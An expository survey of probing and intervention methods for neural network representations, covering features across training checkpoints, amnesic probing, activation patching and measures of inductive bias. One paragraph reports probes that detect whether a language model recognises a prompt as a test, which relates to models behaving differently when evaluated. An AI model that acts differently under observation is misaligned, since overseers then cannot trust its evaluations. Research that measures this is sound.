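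| Rotation since the probe was fitted | Refitted probe | Fixed probe |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| 20° | 97.7% | 97.0% |
| 45° | 97.7% | 92.1% |
| 80° | 97.7% | 63.6% |
| 90° | 97.7% | 50.0% |

A fixed probe can thus remain accurate after a considerable rotation. It can also fail when the direction has not moved, because the average representation can drift along that direction until inputs of both kinds fall on the same side of the old boundary. Refitting only the threshold, or using a score that depends only on how the probe ranks the inputs, shows whether such a drift has caused the failure.

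*Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) used such a ranking score, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Its probes predict whether a model will answer a benchmark question correctly. A probe fitted to Apertus-8B at step 400,000 still scored 0.74 on the final checkpoint, more than two million steps later. Another kind of probe, which modifies the language model's weight matrices, fell from 0.67 to 0.56 when applied to later checkpoints. So how well a fixed probe works on later checkpoints depends on the probe's design as well as on the network.

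One can also compare the directions of refitted probes. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) did this for OLMo, with probes for whether a model recognises a prompt as a test. The cosine of the angle between the pretrained model's probe and those of its post-trained versions was 0.72 (about 44°) for the 7-billion-weight model and 0.83 (about 34°) for the 32-billion-weight one. Among the post-trained versions, it was at least 0.998. Two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would have a cosine close to 0, so post-training seems to have adjusted an existing direction, which then stayed almost the same. Such studies should also report the angle between two probes fitted to different samples from the same checkpoint, because noise in the fitting may account for some of the rotation.

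The result can depend on which token the probe reads. In *Represented but misread* (2026), probes for a text's authorship transferred between pretrained and post-trained models with little loss when they read the tokens of the text. At the last position, just before the model answers, even refitted probes did worse after post-training in four of six model families on at least one collection of texts. Someone who probed only that position might conclude that post-training had removed the information.

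A fixed probe does not have to be fitted. In *Loss-Invariant Projections as Passive Probes of Learned Representations*, Chandrasekhar and Melnyk (2026) projected networks' representations onto 256 random directions that stayed the same throughout training. They compared these projections with how badly the finished network would do on each image. In an image classifier, a refitted probe's squared correlation with this property rose from 0.01 to 0.19 during training, while the average for the random directions stayed at about 0.002. In a network that filled in missing parts of images, the average for the random directions also rose, from 0.0007 to 0.005. A random direction picks up very little of a property confined to a few of the representation's 192 dimensions, so a flat score does not mean that the network learned nothing. The score is closer to a measure of a feature's strength than to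 a test of whether the feature is present.

### Grammar early, facts later

In *Probing Across Time*, an early systematic study of this kind, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) retrained RoBERTa, a refinement of BERT, for a million steps and saved about 62 checkpoints. They fitted a linear probe at each checkpoint for features such as part of speech. Their other tests needed no probe, because the model itself had to fill in a missing word or score a correct sentence higher than an incorrect one.

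With the linear probes, 97% of the improvement came within the first 20% of updates, before the model had finished its first pass through the data. Most tests of facts and common sense needed more than half of training to reach 97% of their best score, and some fluctuated or declined. Many reasoning abilities hardly developed. In one reasoning test, the model had to choose "never" or "always" to complete sentences such as "A chicken ___ has horns". Its score was highest at initialisation and mostly fell during training. When Liu and colleagues trained on text from other domains, the speed of learning changed but the order generally stayed the same.

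Part of the gap between grammar and facts may come from how they were tested. A linear probe could combine information from every layer to identify a word's part of speech, while the model had to rank the right word above every other word in its vocabulary to get a fact right. But RoBERTa also learned several grammatical rules early, as measured by tests where it only had to choose between two sentences, so the probes cannot be the only reason grammar came first.

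Liu and colleagues generally measure learning speed by counting the updates a score needs to reach a given percentage of its maximum, which makes features with a high untrained baseline seem to be learned faster. A score that rises from 60 to 95 reaches 97% of its maximum after only 92% of its gain, while a score that starts at zero has to make 97% of its gain. Measuring progress from the untrained baseline would be fairer.

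Müller-Eberstein and colleagues probed 58 checkpoints from each of five seeds on nine tasks. Scores rose steeply between steps 1,000 and 10,000. Scores for part of speech and topic had passed 90% of their final value by step 10,000, which is 0.5% of training. Scores for grammatical dependencies took about 100,000 steps to reach that level, and those for named entities were still improving after that. Scores for times and numbers levelled off early, while those for people and organisations kept improving, presumably because new names kept appearing in the training data.

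They also examined where in the representation space each probe found its information. For a feature with several values, the probe's weights define a subspace, the set of directions the probe reads. The angle between two subspaces is 0° if they coincide and 90° if they have nothing in common. During the steep phase, the subspaces turned by about 45° from one checkpoint to the next. By the end of training they still turned by 5° to 20° between checkpoints, even though most scores had levelled off long before. For part of speech, description length also kept falling after accuracy had stopped rising.

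### Persistent features in Pythia

If early features matter more to the finished network than late ones, training history is useful even to someone who only cares about the final model. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, tested whether they do in Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. They trained a separate sparse autoencoder for each of four layers at seven checkpoints, from step 0 to step 143,000. They then matched directions, which they call features, across checkpoints by whether they were active on the same tokens, requiring a correlation of at least 0.5.

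A feature counted as persistent if it could be followed through at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0. The smaller model had 51 such features and the larger one had 49. By step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training, 73% of the smaller model's persistent features and 59% of the larger model's were already present. The smaller model was still predicting text badly then, with a loss above 5 nats compared with about 2.9 at the end. (A nat is about 1.44 bits.) About a third of the features present by step 1,000 had been weakly active before training began.

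These percentages are less surprising than they look, because the definition of persistence favours early features. A feature that first appears at step 80,000 cannot qualify, because it can be present at only three of the six checkpoints. Stecher and colleagues report that under a stricter definition, which requires a feature to be present at all six, every persistent feature in the smaller model was there by step 1,000. This follows from the definition, since step 1,000 is one of the six checkpoints.

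In the more informative test, Stecher and colleagues removed all the persistent features at once and measured how much the loss rose. They compared this with the rise from removing features that had the same rank at the end of training but had not persisted. A feature's rank depends on how many narrower features are active mostly on tokens where it is also active. As a control, they also removed features of the lowest rank, expecting almost no rise in loss. The table gives the rise in loss in nats, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

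| Features removed | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent | 0.90 (0.51 to 1.26) | 0.52 (0.48 to 0.56) |
| Same final rank, not persistent | 0.57 (0.27 to 0.90) | 0.14 (0.12 to 0.17) |
| Lowest rank (control) | −0.01 (−0.17 to 0.12) | 0.24 (0.23 to 0.26) |

A rise of 0.90 nats means the model's probability for the correct token falls, on average, by a factor of about 2.5. In the smaller model, the intervals for persistent and non-persistent features overlap widely, so the difference could be chance. In the larger model the difference is clear, but the control did not work as intended. Removing the supposedly unimportant features raised the loss by 0.24 nats, more than removing the high-rank non-persistent features did. Removing persistent features still raised the loss the most, but rank is evidently a poor guide to importance in this model, so matching persistent and non-persistent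 features by rank may not make them comparable.

In Pythia-160M, almost all of the increase in loss comes from removing features that are hard to interpret. Nineteen of the 51 persistent features respond mainly to fragments of characters, web-page markup and the like, and removing them raised the loss by 0.91 nats. Removing the other 32, which respond to things like word endings and connectives, raised it by 0.001 nats. So the experiment gives no reason to think that the early linguistic features people usually probe for are especially important in that model.

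Stecher and colleagues also tried to predict at step 1,000 which features would persist. Given one feature that persisted and one that did not, their classifier ranked the persistent one higher about 80% of the time. Persistent features are rare, though, and in the smaller model only four of the 37 features that the classifier rated most likely to persist did so.

### Features that move or vanish

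A refitted probe's performance at one layer can decline because the feature has become easier to read at another. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues found that tasks drew on similar layers for much of training and separated later, with topic moving to lower layers and sentiment to higher ones.

Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, studied such movement in a small transformer that classifies images. They used sparse autoencoders, and as with probes, they could either reuse one across checkpoints or train a new one at each. A reused autoencoder may fail because the feature has disappeared or because its direction has changed, while a new one may miss a feature that is still there. They tried both and kept whichever matched each feature better.

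Features moved between layers mostly early in training, usually towards shallower layers. At any one starting point, no more than about 4% moved deeper. Deeper layers also settled sooner and more firmly than shallow ones. Järve and colleagues did not repeat the training with other seeds, so these patterns might be partly specific to that run. They are still a good reason to probe several layers at every checkpoint.

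Other features do disappear. In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its input without any change to its weights. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on artificial data where a model could predict correctly either by using the examples in its input or by recalling associations stored in its weights. The models first learned to use the examples. Later they lost this ability and relied on stored associations, while the training loss kept falling. This happened across a range of model sizes and datasets.

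Researchers have proposed several explanations. Barez and colleagues note that regularisation affects how long the ability lasts. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) cites later work that attributes the ability's rise and fall to "strategy coopetition", in which strategies cooperate and compete.

The data fitted both strategies, so which one the models used bears directly on the learner's bias. But the models shifted from learning from context to relying on associations stored in the weights as training continued. A claim about a learner's bias should therefore specify how long training lasts.

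Large changes inside a network can also occur without showing up in the loss. Using autoencoders, Stecher and colleagues counted 612 active features in the last layer of Pythia-160M at step 80,000 and 39 at step 120,000, while the model's loss on held-out text fell steadily. Training the final checkpoint's autoencoder on ten times as much data barely changed the count, so the drop seems to have happened in the layer itself.

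### Probes that succeed before the model does

Billa trained transformers with 405,000 to 151 million weights on eight tasks, such as copying, sorting and addition. At each checkpoint, Billa used a linear probe to predict the next token of the correct answer from the model's last layer. A task counted as learned once the model got at least half of the answers right at three checkpoints in a row. Just before that point, the probes scored much higher than the models. In the smallest model, for example, the probe scored 81% on copying while the model scored 0%, and 75% on addition while the model scored 43%.

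The comparison exaggerates the gap, because the probe is scored on each token and the model on the complete answer. The sum of two two-digit numbers has two or three digits. If each digit were right 75% of the time, independently of the others, the whole answer would be right 42% to 56% of the time, so the different scoring could explain most or all of the gap for addition. It is less likely to explain the gap for copying, because 81% accuracy on each of five tokens would give about 35% fully correct answers, and the model produced none.

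The probe also did well on random initial weights for some tasks, such as comparing two numbers, which has only three possible answers. Billa attributes these high scores to the probe's own ability to learn the task. A high probe score early in training therefore needs the same controls as one at the end.

Billa proposes another early sign, which does not involve a probe. For every task, the number of dimensions the representations effectively use drops sharply in the first 200 to 1,000 steps and then recovers. For hard tasks, the drop always came before the model learned the task. But it came at about the same time for all tasks, so it would precede any ability learned later. Billa also found that the depth of the drop did not predict the order in which models learned tasks of similar difficulty.

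If a probe finds a feature long before the model's behaviour reflects it, a researcher should date separately when the feature became decodable and when the model began to use it. It is less certain whether such early detection could give advance warning of new abilities. Barez and colleagues point out that nearly all the evidence is retrospective, because researchers study the finished mechanism first and then look for early signs of it in saved checkpoints.

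### Agreement between training runs

A training history from a single run could be peculiar to its random seed. *PolyPythias* compared ten seeds at each of five model sizes and found that training was largely stable. According to Barez and colleagues' summary of its results, abilities generally emerged at similar stages and representations developed in similar ways, but a few runs differed substantially. Stecher and colleagues repeated their analysis with three more seeds for the smaller model and two for the larger one, and the number of persistent features varied by no more than 12%.

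The directions that carry a feature are much less consistent across seeds. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues found that probe scores differed only slightly between seeds and that similar layers held most of the information, but the subspaces for the same task at the same step were more than 80° apart. When two models started from the same weights and trained on slightly different data, their subspaces were only about 60° apart. In these models, the starting weights influenced a feature's direction more than small differences in the data did. A probe fitted on one seed is therefore of little use on another, even when refitting the probe for each seed gives almost identical curves.

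Researchers can also find when a result becomes settled by starting several training runs from the same checkpoint and varying one thing, such as the order of the data. According to Barez and colleagues, runs that split early may reach quite different solutions, while runs that split later tend to reach closely connected ones. Splitting a run at several checkpoints and probing each branch would show how far into training a feature can still turn out differently.

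Agreement between seeds does not show how much of the history seen across checkpoints comes from the learner and how much from the training data. The same is true of resemblance between separately trained models.

### Does learning a feature early mean that training favours it?

When a network learns a feature depends partly on how often the feature occurs, so the order of learning does not by itself show which features its inductive bias favors. Barez and colleagues report that language models acquire words in an order that depends mainly on word frequency. In children, the order also depends on factors such as how concrete a word is. A study of a million tokens across five training runs found that models learned frequent tokens earlier and with less variation from run to run.

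Suppose a model needs 1,000 relevant sentences to learn verb agreement and only 100 to learn which river flows through a certain town. If one sentence in ten is relevant to agreement and one in a thousand mentions the river, the model learns agreement after about 10,000 sentences and the river after about 100,000, even though agreement takes ten times as much evidence. This difference in frequency could partly explain Liu and colleagues' finding that models learn grammar before facts, since nearly every sentence provides evidence about grammar and few mention any given fact.

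Stecher and colleagues similarly suggest that a feature active in many contexts receives more of the training signal and is less likely to fade. In the smaller model, 43% of the features with the broadest activity at step 1,000 survived to the end of training, compared with 0.6% of those with the narrowest. If they are right, persistence depends at least partly on what the training text contains.

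Early learning is good evidence that training favours a feature only if other features are rarely learned early. If 70% of favoured features and 40% of the rest were learned early (again invented figures), seeing a feature early would raise the probability that training favours it from 50% to about 64%. That is stronger evidence than the final probe gave in the earlier example, but still far from conclusive.

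Checkpoints are more useful for ruling out particular accounts of how the network learned. A probe score that peaks and then falls while the behaviour improves suggests that the network no longer needs the probed structure, at least at that layer. If two features are both decodable at the end of training, checkpoints can show whether one took 50 times as long as the other to become decodable.

The order in which features are learned is better evidence about the learner when the features occur equally often and are equally useful, as in Lampinen and colleagues' experiment with an easy and a hard feature. When a model is trained on natural text, a researcher can at least plot the probe's score against the number of relevant examples used so far, instead of the number of training steps. This removes the most obvious effect of frequency, but not the effects of a changing learning rate or of features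 that depend on others.

A stronger test keeps the learner the same and changes the data. Chan and colleagues did this for in-context learning, in an experiment described by Barez and colleagues. Transformers developed the ability only when items tended to recur close together and the data included many rare classes. When the data were spread evenly, transformers stored the associations in their weights instead.

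## Testing whether the network uses what the probe finds

The measurements so far all read a network's representations without changing them. They can show that a feature is present, how strong it is and when it appeared, but a network can carry information that never affects its output. We therefore need to distinguish three claims: a feature is decodable, the network uses it (changing it inside the network changes the output), and training favours it over a rival that the data would also allow.

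A network may not use a feature that a probe can decode. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) could decode from BERT, with 85% accuracy, where phrases begin, but removing this information did not make BERT's word predictions worse. A network may also use a feature that training did not favour, because the data left no alternative. In *Supervised and Unsupervised Probing of Shortcut Learning*, Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux (2025) found that BERT learned to answer by a shortcut when the shortcut fitted most of the training examples, and learned to answer without it when they added examples where the shortcut gave the wrong answer.

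### Features that the task does not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks on a task for which a feature was useless, then probed for that feature. The task was natural language inference, deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. From 392,702 training pairs, they kept the 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help a network classify them. For comparison, they trained the same kinds of network on the same number of pairs from the full collection.

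It made almost no difference to the probes' scores. A probe for tense, where chance was 50%, scored 82.8% on one of the LSTMs trained only on the past tense and 82.9% on its counterpart. Across four kinds of network and three features (tense, subject number and object number), the two scores never differed by more than 2.7 percentage points.

Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. When a simple network that adds up word vectors started from random vectors instead, the score for tense fell from 84% to 60%. Even then, the score hardly depended on whether tense had varied in training.

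The filtering was imperfect, since the rule for identifying tense agreed with the standard labels only 89% of the time. But Ravichander and colleagues got a similar result with artificial data. An LSTM had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter, and half of the strings also contained a *c* at a random later position. The *c* did not affect the answer, yet a probe could detect it well above chance. Smaller LSTMs did the task equally well but retained less information about the *c*, so spare capacity may be one reason networks keep information they don't need.

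### Removing a feature

To find out what a finished network uses, Elazar and colleagues removed features from BERT's representations by repeated linear projection:

1. Fit a linear probe for the feature.
2. Delete the part of every vector that the probe reads. For a single direction *w*, this replaces *h* with *h* − (*h*·*w* / ‖*w*‖²) *w*.
3. Fit a new probe to the changed vectors, since the feature may also be readable along other directions, and delete what that probe reads.
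4. Stop when a new probe does hardly better than always guessing the most common value.
5. Pass the changed vectors to the rest of the network and measure its output.

They did this to the vectors BERT uses to predict words. Before any removal, BERT predicted 94% of the words correctly. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

| Feature removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Directions removed, out of 768 | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
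|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probe accuracy did not predict the damage (the rank correlation was close to zero, p = 0.87). This is only weak evidence that the two are unrelated in general, because with six features a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant. But *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) also reports little relationship between the syntax that probes find in language models and the models' performance on tests of syntax.

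The damage also exactly tracks the number of directions removed, so the table should not be read as a ranking of importance, and Elazar and colleagues do not offer one. The comparison with random directions is more informative. Removing the 12 parts of speech did 28 points more damage than removing random directions. For grammatical relations the difference was only five points, because removing any 738 directions leaves little intact.

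Removing a feature can also remove whatever correlates with it. "Amnesic Probing" checked for this by giving BERT the feature's true values as an extra input and retraining the last step. Accuracy recovered to at least 92% for every feature except grammatical relations, where it reached 74%.

In these tests BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the word was hidden, as in BERT's own training, accuracy was 57.7% before anything was removed. Removing information about where phrases start or end lowered it by 0.8 and 1.5 points, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for removing random directions. A feature can therefore be useless for one kind of input and slightly useful for another.

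An unchanged output also doesn't prove that the network ignores a feature. Barez and colleagues point out that a redundant copy or another pathway may preserve the behaviour. Removing a feature by linear projection also leaves nonlinear traces, which later layers can use to rebuild it. Elazar and colleagues removed information about the 12 parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers while leaving the words visible, and probes on later layers scored only 6 to 13 points below normal. Stecher and colleagues removed many related persistent features together, which makes it harder for one to replace another.

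In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) distinguished what a probe can decode from what the language model Gemma-2-2B uses. They broke the model's computation into sparse components and traced which ones contributed to a toxicity probe's score and which to the next word. A model's activations may encode that a quoted message is toxic, for instance, even when the model continues the sentence with a neutral word.

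When Palit and colleagues switched off the components that contributed only to the probe, its average score fell from 102.5 to 41.3 and the next word never changed. Switching off the components that contributed only to the next word changed that word every time and left the score at 101.8. This contrast is partly due to how they selected the components. Switching off the components that contributed to both lowered the score to 36.5 and changed the word in 38% of cases, so the model's representation of toxicity is connected to its output.

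### Activation patching

Removal tests whether the output needs some information. Activation patching tests whether inserting the information is enough to change the output. For the number of an upcoming verb, it works like this:

1. Run the network on "The keys to the old cabinet" and save its representations.
2. Run it on "The key to the old cabinet" and record how likely it considers "are" compared with "is".
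3. Run the second sentence again, but replace the vector at one layer and one token with the vector saved from the first sentence. Let the network compute everything after that as usual.
4. Check whether "are" has become more likely. If it has, the copied vector carries information that affects the choice of verb.
5. Repeat this for other layers, tokens and pairs of sentences, and in the opposite direction.

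One can express the effect as the share of the difference between the two runs that the patch transfers:

share = (patched − recipient) / (source − recipient).

Suppose the log-odds of "are" over "is" are −2 for the singular sentence and 3 for the plural one, a difference of 5. If the patch raises the singular sentence's log-odds to 1, it has transferred 60% of that difference.

Copying a whole vector shows where the relevant information is, but the vector contains much more than number. To test what a probe has found, one can copy only the part that lies along the probe's direction *w*, a variant that Barez and colleagues also describe:

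*h*_new = *h*_recipient + ((*h*_source − *h*_recipient)·*w* / ‖*w*‖²) *w*.

If the output now moves towards "are", the network uses information along that direction. If it doesn't move, the network may get grammatical number from another direction, or may already have passed it on to another token.

### The same information, a different answer

Patching also works between two versions of a model. *Represented but misread* asked six open models, before and after post-training, whether German texts were by a human or an AI. It measured how well the answers separated the two kinds of text by

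*d*′ = √2 · *z*(AUC),

where AUC is the probability that a random AI text gets a higher "AI" score than a random human one, and *z* is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. A *d*′ of 0 is chance, 1 means that the model ranks 76% of such pairs correctly, and a negative value means that it tends to rank them the wrong way round.

For summaries of textbook chapters, probes reached a median *d*′ of 3.70, close to the maximum, but the *d*′ of the pretrained models' own answers ranged from −0.12 to 1.64. Across all texts, post-training lowered the *d*′ of the answers by 0.34 on average. Probing only the tokens of the text would not have revealed this change, because probes on those tokens still transfer between the pretrained and post-trained versions.

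Post-training had the opposite effect on negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China". Probes could separate true from false statements perfectly in all six pretrained models, but the pretrained Apertus model's answers had a *d*′ of −0.88. After supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, *d*′ reached the maximum of 4.54.

To locate these changes, *Represented but misread* copied representations between the pretrained and fine-tuned versions while both processed the same prompt. In the authorship task, copying the fine-tuned model's representations of the text's tokens into the pretrained model halfway through Apertus's layers left the pretrained model's *d*′ at 0.43. Copying the pretrained model's representations of the tokens after the text, which pose the question and prompt the answer, into the fine-tuned model raised its *d*′ from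 −0.04 to 0.41. By that depth, the two versions differed in what they had taken from the text to answer the question.

But post-training also changed the representation of the text. In the lower layers of Apertus, the text's tokens carried part of the difference. For negated statements in another model, OLMo 2, the statement's tokens transferred up to 82% of the improvement.

### When the intervention creates the effect

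An intervention can put a network into a state that no real input would produce, so the result may not show how the network normally works. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that common interventions often push representations outside their natural distribution. Some of these shifts are harmless because the rest of the network does not respond to them, but others activate pathways that are otherwise inactive.

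Suppose a picture classifier represents circles as 1 and squares as −1 along some direction, and a later unit responds only to values near 0. That unit is never active on real pictures. Setting the value to 0 to remove the information about shape would activate the unit and might change the output, even if the network never uses shape.

The usual control is to make an equally large change along random directions. If the output changes just as much, the effect is not specific to the feature. The choice of random directions matters because a network may be insensitive to directions along which its representations hardly vary. *Represented but misread* therefore drew 50 random directions from those along which representations vary most, and another 50 from the differences between random halves of the texts.

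It then took the vector at the point of answering and shifted it along the direction that separates true from false statements. In the fine-tuned Apertus model, this moved the log-odds towards the correct answer by 0.36 nats, more than nearly all control directions did (p = 0.02). In the pretrained model, the effect was no larger than expected by chance.

Patching from a natural input complements the random-direction control because it would expose the problem in the picture classifier, which random directions would not. Patching would set the shape coordinate to 1 or −1, values that real pictures produce. Random directions would barely change the coordinate, so the dormant unit would stay off.

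Patching also carries some risk, because it can put a natural vector beside others that it would never normally accompany. When *Represented but misread* copied the fine-tuned Apertus model's vectors for the tokens after the text into the pretrained model, *d*′ fell from 0.43 to −0.42, far below the fine-tuned model's −0.04. Grant and colleagues propose a training objective that makes harmful shifts less likely by keeping altered representations closer to natural ones.

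### From use to preference

Even a perfect intervention shows only what one trained network does. To tell whether training favoured that solution, we need to know what other solutions the data allowed. Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux's study of shortcuts is useful for this reason. One shortcut in natural language inference is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made up of its words. This correctly predicts that "The pupil was asked by the teacher" implies "The teacher asked", but wrongly predicts that the same sentence implies "The pupil asked the teacher".

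They fine-tuned BERT on ordinary sentence pairs, where such shortcuts work well, and tested it on both ordinary pairs and a challenge set designed to make the shortcuts fail. The table gives the accuracy of a linear probe for the correct answer, where chance is 0.5.

| Pairs used for fine-tuning | Ordinary pairs | Challenge set |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 ordinary | 0.71 | 0.70 |
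| 8,000 ordinary | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| 16,000 ordinary | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| 8,000 ordinary and 8,000 from the challenge set | 0.83 | 0.83 |

BERT showed no sign of the shortcuts before fine-tuning. This is weak evidence on its own because BERT's scores were so close to chance, but DeBERTa, a stronger pretrained model, had no gap between its two scores either (0.68 and 0.70). The gap appeared after fine-tuning on somewhere between 1,000 and 8,000 ordinary pairs. Its size is hard to interpret because Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux could not fully explain why the challenge score dropped at 8,000 pairs and then recovered.

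After 16,000 ordinary pairs, the model's answers on the challenge set were still at chance, although the probe scored 0.72. The probe could therefore decode task-relevant information that the model did not use. Some of that score may reflect what the probe learned from its labels. A probe fitted without labels, to find a direction that gives a statement and its negation opposite values, barely beat chance on the challenge set.

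Most of the ordinary pairs fitted both the shortcuts and a proper analysis of the sentences, and the fine-tuned model relied on the shortcuts. This suggests that the representation's bias favoured the shortcuts, even though the probes had not detected them beforehand. Testing whether extractability can predict such a choice requires experiments with further training. With the mixed data, the same pretrained network learned to do without the shortcuts, and its answers on the challenge set improved substantially. Someone who saw only that network could show that it used better information than the shortcuts, but would be wrong to conclude that training favoured that information.

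*Represented but misread* similarly changed the data, fine-tuning pretrained OLMo 2 on 20,000 ordinary conversations with or without 1,994 judgments about whether a human or an AI wrote a news text. On a separate set of newspaper texts, *d*′ was 2.18 with correct labels and −0.06 both with random labels and without the judgments. Probe results on the text's tokens hardly changed.

But on chat messages, where different properties distinguish human from AI writing, the correctly labelled news examples lowered *d*′ from 0.04 to −0.58. The model's answers to individual messages correlated with the scores of a probe trained to recognise AI-written news from the pretrained model's representations (rank correlation 0.68, compared with 0.04 after training on random labels). The model had learned from the labels to use information it already represented, even where that information was misleading.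 Testing which features the model would have relied on by itself would require labels that fit more than one feature.

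## Measuring inductive bias by training the network further

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, conclude that probing classifiers can measure a pretrained network's inductive bias. Naomi Saphra, writing in The Gradient, cites the same experiments as a reason not to infer inductive bias from a finished network. The two positions are compatible because they concern different rounds of training. Lovering and colleagues measured how easy features were to extract after pretraining and before fine-tuning, and used this to predict the outcome of fine-tuning. Saphra objects to using a measurement at the end of training to explain the training that came before it. The experiments are therefore evidence about the representation's bias, but not about the bias of the learner that produced the representation.

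To compute a feature's description length, Lovering and colleagues trained a classifier on top of the network and updated the network's own weights at the same time. The result shows how quickly fine-tuning would teach the whole network that one feature. A probe on frozen representations might rank the features differently, and they did not test whether it would predict the outcome of fine-tuning equally well.

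### How many counterexamples a network needs

The study set out to explain why BERT relies on the word-overlap shortcut after fine-tuning on natural language inference, even though a better feature was available and the training data favoured it. A probe can recover who did what to whom from BERT with over 90% accuracy, and 10% of the training examples with overlapping words contradicted the shortcut.

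Lovering and colleagues proposed that the feature a network uses after fine-tuning depends on how much easier one feature is to extract than the other, and on how much evidence the fine-tuning data contain against the spurious one. In the invented picture example, let shape be the target feature and colour the spurious one. Red circles labelled A and blue squares labelled B can be sorted correctly by either feature. Red squares labelled B are counterexamples to sorting by colour. If a network sorts by shape without seeing any counterexamples, its bias already favours the target feature, whereas if it needs a large share of them, its bias strongly favours the spurious one.

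They varied the share of counterexamples from 0 to 50% of the training data and recorded the lowest share at which the network made practically no mistakes. They then compared this with the features' relative extractability,

MDL(*s*) / MDL(*t*),

where MDL(*s*) is the description length of the spurious feature and MDL(*t*) that of the target feature. A ratio above 1 means that the target feature is the easier one to learn.

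The first experiments used small LSTMs and sequences of ten numbers. The spurious feature was always whether the number 2 occurred.

| Target feature | MDL(*s*), kilobits | MDL(*t*), kilobits | Relative extractability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The number 1 occurs | 0.36 | 0.29 | 1.259 |
| The first two numbers are equal | 0.42 | 175.74 | 0.002 |
| Two neighbouring numbers are equal | 0.37 | 242.20 | 0.001 |
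| The first and last numbers are equal | 0.37 | 397.64 | 0.001 |

When the target feature was whether the number 1 was present, one counterexample per thousand training examples was enough to eliminate errors. When the target feature was whether the first and last numbers were equal, the LSTMs kept using the spurious feature even when a large share of the data contradicted it. These LSTMs had no pretraining, so this part of the study measures the learner's bias.

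The table mainly shows that one target was easy and three were hard. Sending 200,000 labels without a classifier would take 200 kilobits, so the classifier made the message longer for two of the targets. Lovering and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on the small early blocks of data.

They then fine-tuned five models to distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, using 20 datasets generated from templates. The target features came from three areas of English grammar: subject-verb agreement, words such as "ever" that need a negation or a similar context, and sentences with a missing object, such as "I know what you recognized". The spurious features included sentence length, tense and the presence of particular words. Each dataset started with 2,000 sentences, so a counterexample rate of 0.1% meant about two sentences.

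The table gives the rank correlation between each measure and the share of counterexamples the model needed. A negative correlation with relative extractability means models needed fewer counterexamples when the target feature was relatively easy to extract.

| Model | MDL(*t*) alone | MDL(*s*) alone | Relative extractability |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.44 | −0.71 | −0.82 |
| RoBERTa | 0.14 | −0.73 | −0.74 |
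| T5 | 0.48 | −0.27 | −0.67 |
| LSTM with pretrained GloVe word vectors | 0.36 | −0.49 | −0.58 |
| GPT-2 | −0.08 | −0.45 | −0.50 |

Relative extractability predicted the outcome better than the target feature's difficulty did, but for RoBERTa and GPT-2 it was barely a better predictor than the spurious feature's difficulty alone. This may be partly because the spurious features varied much more in difficulty. For BERT, their description lengths ranged from 12 to 3,421 bits, compared with 93 to 443 bits for the target features.

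When Lovering and colleagues instead measured ease of learning by the area under the loss curve, the result still held for the four pretrained language models, with correlations from −0.56 to −0.81. The LSTM's correlation disappeared (0.02), but its results are harder to interpret anyway because it had learned the target feature on its own in only 11 of the 20 datasets.

The evidence has other limits. The 20 datasets cover only three areas of grammar, so they are not 20 independent tests. Lovering and colleagues also say they have not shown that extractability causes a network to use a feature. They suggest testing this by first training the network on an intermediate task that makes the target feature easier to extract, then checking whether fine-tuning needs fewer counterexamples.

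One of the 20 datasets shows why it matters which bias a study measures. The target feature was agreement between verb and subject, and the spurious feature was agreement with the most recent noun. The target was easier for BERT, taking 113 bits compared with 305 for the spurious feature, a ratio of 2.7. Lovering and colleagues found that when the target feature was easier, models tended to adopt it even without counterexamples. BERT's representation therefore seems to favour agreement with the subject, whereas the transformers in *Transformers Generalize Linearly*, trained from scratch, systematically chose the most recent noun. The tasks differ, so pretraining may not be the whole explanation, but we would expect such a difference if pretraining on ordinary text can change which rule a network prefers.

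### Comparing representations by Bayesian evidence

Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, go further and argue that the purpose of probing should be to measure inductive bias. They freeze the representation, treat it and the probe as one model, and ask how probable the correct labels were under that model before the probe had seen any of them.

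Let *y* be all the labels in the dataset, *h* all the representations, and *f* the outputs of a probe for those representations. A probe specification *P* fixes the probe's design and how likely each setting of its weights is before training. The Bayesian evidence is

*p*(*y* | *h*, *P*) = ∫ *p*(*y* | *f*) *p*(*f* | *h*, *P*) d*f*.

The evidence for a probe specification *P* is the probability of the correct labels, averaged over all the probes that *P* allows. Immer and colleagues define a representation's inductive bias for a task as the highest evidence that any specification achieves with that representation.

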